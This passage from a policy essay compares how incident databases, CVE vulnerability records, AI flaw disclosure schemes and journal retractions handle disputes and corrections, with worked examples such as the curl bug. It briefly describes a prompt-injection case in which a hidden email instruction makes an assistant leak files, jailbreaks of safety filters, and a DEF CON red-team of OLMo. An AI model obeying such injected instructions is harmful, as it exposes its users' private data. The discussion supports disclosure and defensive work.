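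The counts can mislead too, as NHTSA warns. More than one company may report the same crash, and the data don't include how many miles each company's cars drove. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it crash data will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them. Ranking AI developers by self-reported incidents would likewise make those that monitor their systems closely look worse, and would give them some reason to monitor less.

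### Errors that nobody disputes

All these databases produce figures on reports, replies or disputes, but none gives the share of entries that are wrong. The CPSC's 149 accepted claims include only errors that a company noticed, thought worth contesting and could prove. They exclude errors that went unchallenged because the manufacturer never opened the CPSC's letter, or unproven because it couldn't get the cot back for testing.

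In a hypothetical database of 10,000 entries, subjects dispute 200, and the editors correctly find that 140 of those are wrong and 60 are right. No one disputes the other 9,800.

| Share of undisputed entries that are wrong | Undisputed errors | All errors | Share of all errors caught by disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49 | 189 | 74% |
| 5% | 490 | 630 | 22% |
| 20% | 1,960 | 2,100 | 7% |

In the first row, disputes find most of the errors, so the editors can reasonably wait for complaints. In the last row, disputes miss nearly all of them. The database would publish the same dispute statistics in all three cases, with 200 claims and a 70% success rate.

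Better reporting of outcomes would still help. Congress requires the CPSC to tell it every year how many reports and comments the agency received, published, and corrected or removed. AI record keepers could easily publish the same numbers and the reason for each change. Those figures can't fill in the first column of the table, but they would show whether record keepers were mostly fixing names or withdrawing accusations.

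Estimating a database's error rate requires checking entries that nobody has disputed, roughly as the Federal Trade Commission did with credit reports. An AI database could draw 300 undisputed entries at random, ask the subject and the original source about each, and look for later court rulings or official findings. If 15 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. The auditors should count entries they couldn't check separately, because treating them as correct could understate the error rate.

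An audit of this size can measure how common the problem is, but it will not find every case. The AI Incident Database has roughly 1,460 incidents, so a sample of 300 would have only a one-in-five chance of including the Spring crash.

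## Software vulnerability records and AI flaw reports

The CPSC gives a manufacturer about two weeks' notice before it publishes a consumer's report. People who find security flaws in software usually give the company longer, because publishing a flaw tells attackers about it as well as customers. In a practice known as coordinated disclosure, they report the flaw privately and announce when they will publish it. The company can object, but that doesn't normally change the date.

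### Publishing on a fixed date

Suppose a researcher finds that a hotel chain's booking app lets any guest read other guests' passport numbers. The researcher sends the chain a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a deadline of 45 days. Ideally, the chain fixes the app and the two sides publish on an agreed day. If the chain replies that the app works as intended, or doesn't reply, the researcher publishes on day 45.

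CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between researchers and software companies, sets a 45-day deadline in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, whether or not a fix exists. The centre thinks 45 days is tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter period would help. It also warns that without responsible disclosure, frustrated researchers would publish flaws on their own to force companies to act.

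Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, adopted deadlines after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting companies choose the date. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes in that period took over six months and some never came. The team's figures, updated to July 2025, cover 1,927 flaws reported since February 2015. Companies fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period, and Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix. There is no comparison group, so the figures don't show how much the deadline sped up fixes.

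Deadlines are now getting shorter because of AI. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic announced new policies within three days of each other.

| Organisation | Deadline after the private report | If attackers are already using the flaw | Main grounds for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Often sooner | Fixes that require changes to a standard or an operating system's core |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days, under a separate Google policy | Rare exceptions |
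| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws; 45 for others | 7 days | Usually 14 more days if a fix is close |

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that AI helps attackers find the same flaws as researchers and lets them work out almost immediately, from a published fix, what was wrong. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) likewise reports that different people are increasingly finding the same bug. A flaw that would once have stayed secret for months may now stay secret for only weeks, so delaying disclosure protects users less.

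Project Zero is shortening its deadline gradually because software companies worried that an abrupt cut would expose users while companies were still speeding up their work, and that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. An AI database that gave subjects three days to answer a complaint would run the same risk.

The two policies treat disagreements about severity differently. Project Zero ignores severity when setting the date, since attackers can find a minor flaw as easily as a serious one. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic generally accepts the judgment of the software's maintainer. A maintainer who calls a flaw "medium" instead of "high" can therefore gain 15 days, but that is a fairly short extension, and accepting the maintainer's rating avoids many arguments.

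Project Zero has also stopped making the publication date depend on whether a company has fixed the flaw. For many reports, it used to exchange several emails about whether the flaw was fixed, and it now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. It will still track fixes and tell companies when a fix is missing.

CERT/CC publishes statements from companies that disagree with its assessment, so even a company that denies the flaw exists can respond publicly. These statements are replies in the sense used for AI records. Under Project Zero's older policy, if a company said that a reported flaw was invalid or that it wouldn't fix it, the team opened the report to the public, marked it "WontFix" and added its own assessment of the company's response. A company that wanted the details kept secret therefore had to treat the flaw as real. An evaluator could apply the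 same reasoning to an AI developer that calls a finding harmless but also too dangerous to publish.

Customers normally know nothing about a flaw during the waiting period. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week, giving the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). An AI evaluator could do this too, but announcing "we have reported a problem with this company's hiring model" might harm the company as much as the finding itself, and the company would have nothing specific to rebut.

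### Disputing a CVE record

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which helped to inspire the AI Incident Database, gives public software flaws a number and a short record. MITRE, a US non-profit, does much of the central work, but CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign most of the numbers. CNAs include software companies, open-source projects, researchers and national response teams. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counts nearly 500 CNAs and notes that their areas of responsibility increasingly overlap.

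The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the authority with the most suitable remit, often the company that makes the product, the first chance to assign a number to a flaw. If the flaw is already public, the company has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or doesn't answer, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether the flaw exists. If the flaw isn't yet public and the company denies that it exists, whoever wants a number has to open a dispute.

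Anyone can also dispute a record after publication. The current rules refer them to a separate procedure set out by the CVE Program (2022).

1. The objector sends written reasons, ideally with evidence, to the authority responsible for the record.
2. The authority acknowledges them within three business days.
3. It then has five business days to decide, or to tell everyone that it needs longer. If the extension exceeds 15 business days, the objector can go to the Root.
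4. If the authority accepts the objection, it changes the record. If it doesn't, it has to tell the objector in writing, and the objector can appeal to the Root and then to a top-level Root.
5. The Council of Roots can take up a case that the top-level Root has decided. Its decision is final, and if it declines the case, the top-level Root's decision stands.

An objector should therefore get a first answer, or at least a request for more time, within about eight business days. The AI Incident Database doesn't promise an answer. It could hardly staff four levels of review, but it could ask one person who hadn't worked on the entry to hear appeals.

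The procedure provides for a "disputed" tag when a researcher and a company contradict each other and neither can prove its case. An authority that adds the tag must explain the disagreement in the record, and programme members must show both wherever they display the record. If a higher level upholds an objection but the authority refuses to change its record, a backup authority adds the tag. VulDB, a vulnerability database that also assigns CVE numbers, adds the objector's reasons to the public entry and asks the objector for proof that is short and professional.

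*CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the We Speak CVE podcast with CVE board members, says that the "disputed" tag can be temporary or indefinite. A record with the tag may therefore still be under investigation, or people may have stopped trying to resolve the dispute years ago. A date and a note on what evidence would settle the dispute would help readers tell the difference.

If the authority concludes that there was never a flaw, or that two numbers cover the same one, it can reject the record, but it must explain why. The number stays in the public list, marked "REJECTED", and nobody reuses it. An engineer who finds it in an old security report can look it up and learn to ignore it. The explanation normally replaces the original description, so the reader can no longer see what the record claimed. This is still much better than the dead link a reader could find after the AI Incident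 Database withdraws an entry.

### The curl bug that scored 9.8

One well-documented dispute concerns curl, a free data-transfer program built into many products. Its `--retry-delay` option sets how many seconds curl waits before repeating a failed transfer. Older versions multiplied that number by 1,000 to get milliseconds, and a large enough number overflowed the space reserved for the result. On Windows, this happened with delays of more than about two million seconds, or 25 days. A user who set a very long delay might see curl retry within seconds.

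A researcher reported a flaw to the curl project in July 2019. The project's security team decided it was an ordinary bug, fixed it two days later and released the fix that September. On 22 August 2023, the bug appeared in the CVE list as a vulnerability, CVE-2020-19909. MITRE had assigned the number at an anonymous person's request. The project found out three days later from an email to its mailing list.

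The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service that adds severity scores to CVE records, scored a bug in curl 9.8 out of 10. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, protested in a blog post, *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023), that other websites were already repeating the score.

Stenberg asked MITRE to reject the record. In a second post, *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023), he argued that even with no delay, curl would only make several transfers in quick succession, as a browser does on every visit to a website. He added that nobody would trigger the bug except on purpose.

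MITRE refused, and curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023) reproduces its reasons. MITRE wrote that an integer overflow is a valid weakness and that it could lead to denial of service if curl retried far more often than the user had asked. MITRE acknowledged that there were "multiple perspectives" and marked the record as disputed.

Stenberg had more success with the NVD, which explained that it scores the worst case when information is sparse. It had originally scored the bug as one that an attacker could exploit over a network, with severe effects on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. It revised the score to reflect an attacker with access to the computer and a small effect on availability. Stenberg still complained that the NVD had relied on Reddit discussions and hadn't looked at the code.

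| | Before the objections | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Published | Still published |
| Label | None | Disputed |
| Description | An integer overflow caused by a "crafted value" | An overflow caused by "a large value", with a note that many parties see no direct security impact |
| NVD score | 9.8 (critical) | 3.3 (low) |

MITRE's *CVE-2020-19909* (2023) shows that MITRE last edited its part of the record on 28 August, six days after publication. The change history on NVD's *CVE-2020-19909* dates the new score to 5 September. But the record was still in the list in October 2026, more than three years later.

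curl seems to have had the better argument, since its developers knew the code and MITRE's example of harm required a user to type a number that nobody would type. Under the 2026 rules, behaviour without a security impact shouldn't count as a vulnerability. But the same rules tell an authority that can't reach a clear decision to assign a number anyway, so that people can at least discuss the issue. MITRE might well make the same choice today.

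The score probably did more damage than the record. A company that automatically blocks software with critical flaws would have reacted to the 9.8 regardless of the description. Scoring the flaw "unknown" would have been more honest than assigning the worst case, which looked like a measurement. The case also shows the value of deciding separately whether something happened and how serious it was. The NVD lowered the score within two weeks, even though curl and MITRE never agreed on whether there was a vulnerability. An AI incident editor could likewise lower an entry from "severe" to "minor" while the parties still disputed whether the AI caused the harm.

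### When companies number their own flaws

Stenberg's solution was to make curl a numbering authority, which happened in January 2024. According to *curl is a CNA* (2024), nobody else can now register a CVE for curl without involving the project, although an appeal is still possible. Stenberg had said that becoming a numbering authority was basically the only way to prevent bogus records, which he called rather problematic.

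The curl project now has the first say on whether curl has a flaw, which is a problem for readers of the records. A company in that position usually knows the product best, but it may be reluctant to assign CVE numbers, because each one may look like an admission and create work for its customers. The people reporting flaws aren't neutral either, since a CVE number can help a researcher's reputation.

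Under the programme's rules, other authorities should agree when a company says its product has a vulnerability, but there is no matching rule for when a company denies it. This difference makes sense because a company rarely invents a flaw in its own product. AI record keepers could likewise accept a developer's admission on less evidence than its denial.

Under a rule added in August 2026, a company also loses its right of first refusal if researchers can't request a number from it without accepting terms that restrict publication. The company therefore can't make researchers promise silence and then use its priority to keep the flaw off the list.

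Appeals sometimes work. Minutes of the CVE Board, the programme's governing body, describe a researcher who reported a flaw to a company that was its own numbering authority. The two sides disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability, so another numbering authority took the dispute to MITRE on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself.

According to MITRE, disputes after publication are more common than disputes over whether a vulnerability exists. This doesn't prove that companies rarely deny real flaws, because a researcher who is told that a flaw isn't a vulnerability may move on to another product instead of disputing the decision.

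### Which AI flaws fit

The CVE rules forbid authorities from basing a decision on the type of technology alone, and mention AI by name. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an AI assistant forward its owner's private files to a stranger, that leak could get a CVE number like any other, because someone has gained access to confidential data.

Many other AI flaws don't clearly meet the programme's definition of a vulnerability, which requires an effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a breach of a security policy. For example, a hiring model that marks down women's applications probably doesn't qualify, however much harm it does.

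Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety restrictions, are a borderline case. The rules advise against treating the ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A developer could describe almost any safety filter as inherently imperfect. One successful jailbreak would then be weak evidence of a vulnerability, and the researcher would have to show that the filter fails so often that it is hardly a defence.

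### A trial at DEF CON

In August 2024, hackers at DEF CON, a large annual security conference in Las Vegas, tried out a way of reporting this wider range of flaws. *To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes the trial. The 495 participants evaluated OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and a panel from OLMo's safety programme judged their evaluations. To win a cash prize, a participant had to show that the developer needed to tell the public more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards.

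The panel therefore ruled on changes to the documentation, which are far easier to make than changes to a model. If a model card implied that the model refused dangerous requests in every language, and a participant showed that it often complied in Swahili, the developer could correct the card the same day. Users would then know about the flaw, but the model would still comply in Swahili. A developer could resolve any number of flaws this way, by adding warnings without changing the model.

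This standard also gives a panel something definite to rule on, because the panel can compare the test results with a sentence in the card. The standard works less well if the card doesn't mention the behaviour. A participant may then argue that any reasonable user would expect better, and the developer may reply that it never promised anything.

The judges came from the developer's side, as they do when a software company assigns numbers to flaws in its own products. The Allen Institute had opened its model to hackers and offered to pay them, so it was probably more receptive than a company that could lose customers. The trial is good evidence that hundreds of people can test one model under a common procedure, but weaker evidence about how fairly a commercial developer would judge the results.

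### Proposals for AI flaw disclosure

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a broader system. An independent panel would settle disputes instead of the developer. Model cards would describe intended behaviour in more detail, and the range of acceptable reports could grow as people found problems the developer hadn't foreseen. The system would also verify some reports automatically, which would help developers that receive thousands of them.

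*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses on getting reports to the right people. It proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, agreed rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and shared infrastructure to pass a report to everyone it affects. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on others, and a researcher shouldn't have to find a contact and argue the case at each company separately.

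*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports legal protections, or "safe harbors", for third-party evaluators and a system for reporting harms after a model's release. Without legal protection, a researcher who fears a lawsuit or a closed account may drop a sound finding as soon as the developer objects.

So far, AI flaw reports are handled mostly through separate arrangements. Security flaws in AI products can get CVE numbers, and some developers pay for reports, though the two sides can disagree about the rules afterwards, as Anthropic and Cathedral did. Anthropic's new deadlines apply to flaws that its model Claude finds in other people's software, while a separate policy covers outsiders' reports about Anthropic. Researchers who report harmful behaviour that isn't a security flaw still have no equivalent of the CVE programme's Roots to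 appeal to if the developer says that its model is working as intended.

### A failure in one answer out of 200

An appeal body for AI flaws would have a harder job than the Roots because a tester and a developer may get different results from the same input, which was not a problem in the curl dispute.

Suppose a tester puts the same question about a child's dose of paracetamol to a pharmacy's chatbot 800 times, and four of the answers recommend a dangerous amount. The failure rate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 1.3%. The pharmacy repeats the question 100 times, sees no dangerous answers and tells the tester that it can't reproduce the problem.

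If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the chance of 100 safe answers in a row is 0.995^100, or about 61%. The pharmacy's test is therefore almost no evidence against the report. The pharmacy would need about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Marking the report as "not reproduced" in a database after 100 attempts would be true but misleading.

Suppose the supplier updates the model before the pharmacy runs the longer test. Six hundred safe answers would suggest that the new version fails less than about 0.5% of the time, but they wouldn't show that the old version was safe. If the model runs only on the supplier's computers, the old version may no longer be available, and the tester's saved transcripts may be the best evidence left. They should include the date, the settings and the safe answers as well as the dangerous ones, because readers can't judge the failure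 rate from four dangerous answers without the other 796.

The two sides could also accept the 0.5% figure but disagree about whether it is a flaw. The pharmacy might say that every chatbot makes mistakes and that its website promises only "general health information". At a 0.5% error rate, if 100,000 parents ask this question each month, about 500 will get a dangerous answer. If the pharmacy had stated in advance that such errors would occur less than 0.1% of the time, the tester's result would contradict it, because even the low end of the interval is about 0.2%. Without a stated limit, a panel has to decide what the pharmacy should have promised, which is much closer to making policy than to checking a fact.

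A repair may also be partial. If the next version gives a dangerous answer one time in 2,000, the pharmacy will call the problem fixed, but the tester may disagree. Project Zero's new policy would suit this case well, because the tester could publish each version's rate of dangerous answers on the announced date without judging whether the problem was fixed.

Software researchers delay publication mainly to keep a flaw from attackers until users have a fix. That reason applies to a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, but hardly to the paracetamol answers, which no attacker needs and which parents would want to know about immediately. The pharmacy should get a few days to check the transcripts for mistakes, but it has a weak case for 45 days.

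## Academic retractions and how readers take corrections

A "disputed" tag on a software flaw helps only if people notice it and change their minds. Academic publishing has better evidence on this than software does, because researchers can track which later papers cite a retracted one. Psychologists have also tested what people still believe after reading a correction. None of the studies below used AI records, so applying them to incident entries and evaluation reports is an inference.

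### From correction to removal

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) is a membership organisation that advises journals on mistakes and misconduct. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) confirmed that nine of ten large publishers were members. COPE issued the third version of its retraction guidelines in September 2025, along with separate guidance on expressions of concern, which warn readers about possible problems in a paper.

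Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises the tests for corrections and retractions, and Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* quotes the test for expressions of concern. The grounds for removal are in *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) from NISO, a US organisation that sets information standards for publishers and libraries.

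| Step | Test | What readers can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A small error that doesn't affect the conclusions and involves no misconduct | The whole paper, with a notice of the change |
| Expression of concern | Substantial and credible concerns, but too little information to decide whether the paper needs a correction or a retraction | The whole paper, with a linked warning |
| Retraction | Clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, or of misconduct such as plagiarism or compromised peer review | Normally the whole paper, marked as retracted |
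| Removal | A court order, a risk to privacy, health or someone's legal rights, or a missing licence | The title, the authors and a notice giving the reasons |

COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) state that retractions are meant to correct the literature, not punish the authors. An editor can therefore retract a paper over an honest mistake without proving fraud.

Readers as well as authors can raise a concern, and a retraction notice may now name the reader who did so, with that person's permission. The editor makes the final decision, unless the editor has a conflict of interest. JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions* allows editors to retract a paper over its authors' objections and publish a notice whose wording the authors haven't accepted. COPE adds that editors shouldn't wait for uncooperative authors or for the outcome of a university's investigation. However, NISO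 wants publishers to make reasonable efforts to show authors the notice before it appears, and COPE recommends offering a new review to authors whose papers may have been included in a mass retraction through no fault of their own.

This system depends on an editor who didn't write the paper. METR publishes its own evaluation reports and ProPublica its own investigations, so if either stood by a mistaken finding, nobody else could retract it. An evaluator could partly fix this by giving an outsider, named in advance, the power to attach a notice to its reports.

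The expression of concern is the closest thing journals have to a "disputed" label. COPE recommends one when resolving a credible concern will take several months. The editor may later correct the paper, retract it, find that it needs no change, or report that the concern can't be resolved, in which case the notice can stay permanently. Editors have been wary of using expressions of concern. In a discussion on COPE's *Expressions of Concern* page, one participant said others see the notice as a "mini-retraction", and another mentioned its stigma and said it was unclear how to lift one. Publishers also vary greatly in how often they use them. In Oppenlaender's data, SAGE had 467 expressions of concern and 1,217 retractions, while IEEE had one expression of concern and 10,094 retractions.

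Adding a review date and a note on what evidence is missing would help with CVE's "disputed" tag, and could also reduce the stigma of a label on an AI record. For example, "Disputed: we are waiting for the crash investigators' report and will review this entry by 1 October" sounds much less like a verdict than "Disputed" alone.

### How long a wrong paper stands

Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record. RetractBASE's *2025 insights*, a report on an open database of retractions, counted 6,844 retraction notices in 2025, 18.5% fewer than in 2024, but warns that recent records may be incomplete. (It also reports that the number of retracted articles fell from 3,715 to 1,473, and calls this a drop of 151%. The drop was about 60%.)

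These totals are a poor guide to how much published research is wrong, because one large batch of retractions can change a whole year's total. The journal *Heliyon* issued 24 retractions in 2024 and 612 in 2025. Rates also differ widely between publishers, with about four retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier and 320 at Hindawi. Hindawi published many fraudulent papers, but a publisher that never looks for fraud would have a very low rate. For the same reason, an AI database with no corrections should worry readers more than one with a few dozen.

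Such figures are even harder to interpret when a publisher removes papers, as the ACM, a professional society for computing, does. Of its 354 retractions, 98.3% relate to a single incident, and the ACM attributes none to plagiarism or misconduct. It also keeps removed works in an archive that the public can't see, so outsiders can't tell whether it published hardly any other bad papers, left others in place or removed them quietly.

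Retractions are slow. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) reports an average delay of 918 days, or two and a half years, from publication to retraction for 15,461 retracted articles published between 2012 and 2021. Oppenlaender found median delays ranging from 41 days at one publisher to 1,568 at another.

Much of the time between publication and retraction may pass before anyone complains. If a reader reports a faulty graph 800 days after publication and the editor retracts the paper on day 860, the editor took only two months to act. *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026) relays a report in *Nature* that journals usually don't disclose when they learned of a problem, so nobody has good data on how long they take to act. An AI record keeper could avoid this gap by publishing the date of each complaint next to the date of the decision.

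COPE sets no deadline because cases vary so much. Andrew Grey, a researcher whose work has led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that this was too vague, and that journals should publish a notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract. The US National Academies have since proposed specific targets. According to their *Corrections and Retractions* page, which summarises a report of 24 November 2026, editors should aim to assess a concern by week 4. By week 12 they should have published a final or interim notice, or be putting a decision into effect, and by week 25 they should have resolved most cases. Half a year is a long time to wait for a correction to an AI evaluation, but an interim notice can be published in less than 12 weeks.

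The Academies also want editors to judge a paper's reliability separately from any inquiry into misconduct. Editors of AI incident records could likewise correct an entry that names the wrong developer without first deciding whether the journalist was careless or was misled by the company.

The National Academies planned to publish a report on 19 November but delayed it by five days to correct references that gave some authors' first names wrongly. The Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) explains the delay and says that staff rechecked every citation. Explaining the error publicly was harder than fixing it quietly, but it let readers with an early copy know what was wrong.

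Even a prompt notice may arrive after most people have stopped looking. Academica's *Article retractions take too long to influence public discourse* summarises a study of more than 3,000 retracted papers, most of which had already lost the public's attention by the time they were retracted. An incident entry about a notorious chatbot failure probably also gets most of its visitors in the first weeks, which is another reason to word it carefully on the first day.

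### What later papers say about a retraction

Some people keep using retracted papers, and they seldom mention the retraction. In the largest study of this, *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) started with 169,434 citations to 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They could get the full text of some of the citing papers, and found 48,134 passages that cited a retracted paper. Of these, 13,252 came after the retraction, and only 722 of those (5.4%) acknowledged it.

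The other 94.6% weren't all mistakes, since some authors had probably finished their papers before the retraction, and others may have cited a retracted paper for a point that was still sound. But Hsiao and Schneider also found that authors discussed the papers in much the same way before and after retraction, which is hard to explain if most of them knew about the retractions.

Later evidence is no more encouraging. *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* (Bakker, 2025), a slide presentation for the National Academies, says that generally about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction. In 2026, Retraction Watch covered a study that found "black marks" on published papers don't change how often others cite them. In June 2026, it also reported that a new flagging system had found scores of retracted papers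 in Cochrane reviews, which pool medical studies to guide treatment. If professional evidence reviewers miss retractions, a busy hospital manager is likely to miss a correction to an AI incident record.

### Passing the status on

Many researchers never return to the journal's page. They work from a saved PDF, a library database or a list of references they built years ago. NISO's recommendation is meant to make retractions visible in those places too.

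When a journal retracts a paper, NISO wants the publisher to put "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title, including in the citation that readers download. Without the colon, software might confuse a retracted paper with one whose title uses the word "retracted" in another sense. The publisher should also watermark the PDF and add the date of retraction. The retraction notice should have its own web address and be free to read, and the notice and the paper should link to each other. The publisher should send the new status in machine-readable form to the databases and archives that received the original.

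An expression of concern is less likely than a retraction to reach readers. Publishers don't usually change the paper's title or watermark its PDF, so a saved copy may carry no sign of the warning. "Disputed" labels on AI records would have the same weakness if they appeared only on the website.

Suppose a researcher downloads the AI Incident Database in March to study accidents involving delivery robots and finds 40. In May the editors learn that two of the 40 involved a remote-controlled toy, and they withdraw both entries. In June the researcher publishes the count of 40, and an insurer then uses it. Neither has seen the correction on the database's website.

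A few extra fields in the dataset would help. For an invented entry, they might look like this.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 9041, which editors never reuse |
| Status | Corrected |
| Claim affected | Name of the developer |
| Date of change | 4 May 2026 |
| Notice | Link to a page with the old and new wording |
| Last check against later reports | 4 May 2026 |

With these fields, the researcher's software could compare the March copy with the current one just before publication and list every entry that had changed. The "claim affected" field would let the researcher skip corrections that don't affect the study. For example, a correction to a developer's name matters in a ranking of developers but not in a count of injuries. Sites that collect benchmark scores need the same kind of notice, since a developer can correct a system card score in its changelog while copies elsewhere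 stay unchanged.

NISO warns that people and software may take a missing tag to mean that a paper has no problems, although a publisher may have had legal reasons for leaving it out. An empty status field would be just as ambiguous, because an editor could have checked the entry and found nothing wrong, or nobody could have looked at it since 2021. Readers could distinguish these cases if the entry included the date of the last check.

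For removed papers, NISO recommends a "tombstone" page that keeps the title, the authors and the reasons for removal. Such a page would suit an incident entry that editors withdraw because no AI was involved. If editors removed an entry to protect a private individual, such as a nurse, the tombstone would have to leave out that person's name.

None of this has been tested for AI records, and NISO's recommendations are voluntary even for journals. A status field also can't help researchers who don't check it. But it takes little effort to add, and without a status field or something similar, a notice can't reach a downloaded dataset.

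### Asking the author first

A critic can prevent some errors by showing a draft to the person it criticises. Data Colada, a blog by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons, has a policy of sending researchers a draft of any post about their work. The bloggers ask what they should change and invite a response, which they link to from the post. The researchers can't stop publication.

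Simonsohn gives another reason for the practice in *Menschplaining* (2016), which is that thinking about how the authors will react improves the writing. It's harder to speculate about people's motives in a draft they will read.

The bloggers have made exceptions to their practice of asking for comments before publishing. One was *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), the first of four posts alleging faked data in papers by Francesca Gino, then a Harvard Business School professor. Gino denies the allegations and later sued the bloggers. The bloggers explained in the post that they hadn't asked for comments because several weeks of back-and-forth would have served little purpose. They had already taken their concerns to Harvard, which had presumably checked them, the journals had received requests to retract the papers, and people were already discussing the case in public.

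Critics of AI systems could adopt both the rule and the habit of explaining exceptions. Cohere's researchers did not say when they first showed Arena a draft of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, so readers don't know whether Arena had a chance to correct the benchmark's name before publication. But early contact also gives a company time to prepare its lawyers or brief friendly journalists, and it may make an employee who leaked the evidence easier to identify. A critic with a vulnerable source may therefore have good reason to give only a day's notice, or none.

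### What people remember after a correction

Readers who see a correction may still rely on the original claim. Johnson and Seifert (1994) showed this in *Sources of the continued influence effect*. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint cans and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one explained that the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas when asked what had caused the explosions or the thick smoke. This happened even when the correction came immediately after the original message.

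Participants referred to the paint and gas less often when they also read about evidence of arson, which gave them a different explanation for the fire. They seem to have needed some explanation, which a correction that only ruled out the paint and gas did not provide.

It is uncertain how much misinformation still influences people after a correction. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a slight remaining influence on average, with a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found a very large remaining effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. The two teams chose different studies, so a single figure for the effect would be misleading.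 The safest reading is that corrections work, but often not completely.

Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and worse after a delay or when people had seen the claim several times. A correction from the database may therefore persuade readers more than a rebuttal on the company's website.

Correcting an error rarely strengthens people's belief in it. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, reported that conservatives became more likely to believe that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction of that claim. But Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested for this effect on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants and found essentially none. Record keepers therefore have little reason to leave an error uncorrected for fear of a backfire.

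The fire experiment suggests how an editor might correct the entry on the Tesla crash in Spring, Texas. Writing only "Investigators found that cruise control was off" removes a cause and leaves readers wondering why the car hit a tree. The editor could instead write "Investigators found that cruise control was off and blamed the driver's speed, alcohol and sedating antihistamines," which gives readers another explanation. Nobody has tested this on incident entries, but the longer sentence is more informative either way.

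Sometimes an editor has no replacement explanation to offer. If a company proves that its hiring model didn't reject an applicant but nobody knows what did, the editor shouldn't suggest a likely cause just to make the correction more convincing.

### "Disputed" and "rated false"

The wording of a label affects belief too. Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, showed news headlines to about 3,000 Americans recruited online. Some participants saw false headlines without a label, some saw them tagged "Disputed", and some saw them tagged "Rated false".

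| Label on the false headlines | Share who thought them accurate |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| "Disputed" | 19% |
| "Rated false" | 16% |

"Rated false" worked better than "Disputed", but only by three percentage points. The ten-point drop caused by "Disputed" matters more for AI records, because a record keeper may use the word neutrally to mean that an argument is still open, while readers seem to take it as evidence against the claim.

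Lowering readers' belief in a headline is a benefit when the headline is false. But a company can also dispute a true incident entry, and if "Disputed" has a similar effect there, the company can make readers doubt the entry just by objecting. This is a reason to ask for some evidence before adding the label, and to name the objector, as in "The manufacturer disputes this", so that readers know the objection comes from an interested party. A label that names the manufacturer might have a smaller effect than the tags Clayton and colleagues tested, which imitated Facebook's tags based on fact-checkers' judgments.

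Newer evidence supports labeling false claims in general. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, found across 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans that warnings reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and sharing by about 25%. These are proportional reductions, so they can't be compared directly with the percentage points in the table.

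### The entries without a label

If a website marks some claims as false, readers may conclude that it has checked the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their first experiment, with 5,271 online participants, warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. In the second, 1,568 participants said which headlines they would consider sharing.

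| What participants saw | Would share false headlines with a warning | Would share false headlines without one |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings on some false headlines and "true" marks on some true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

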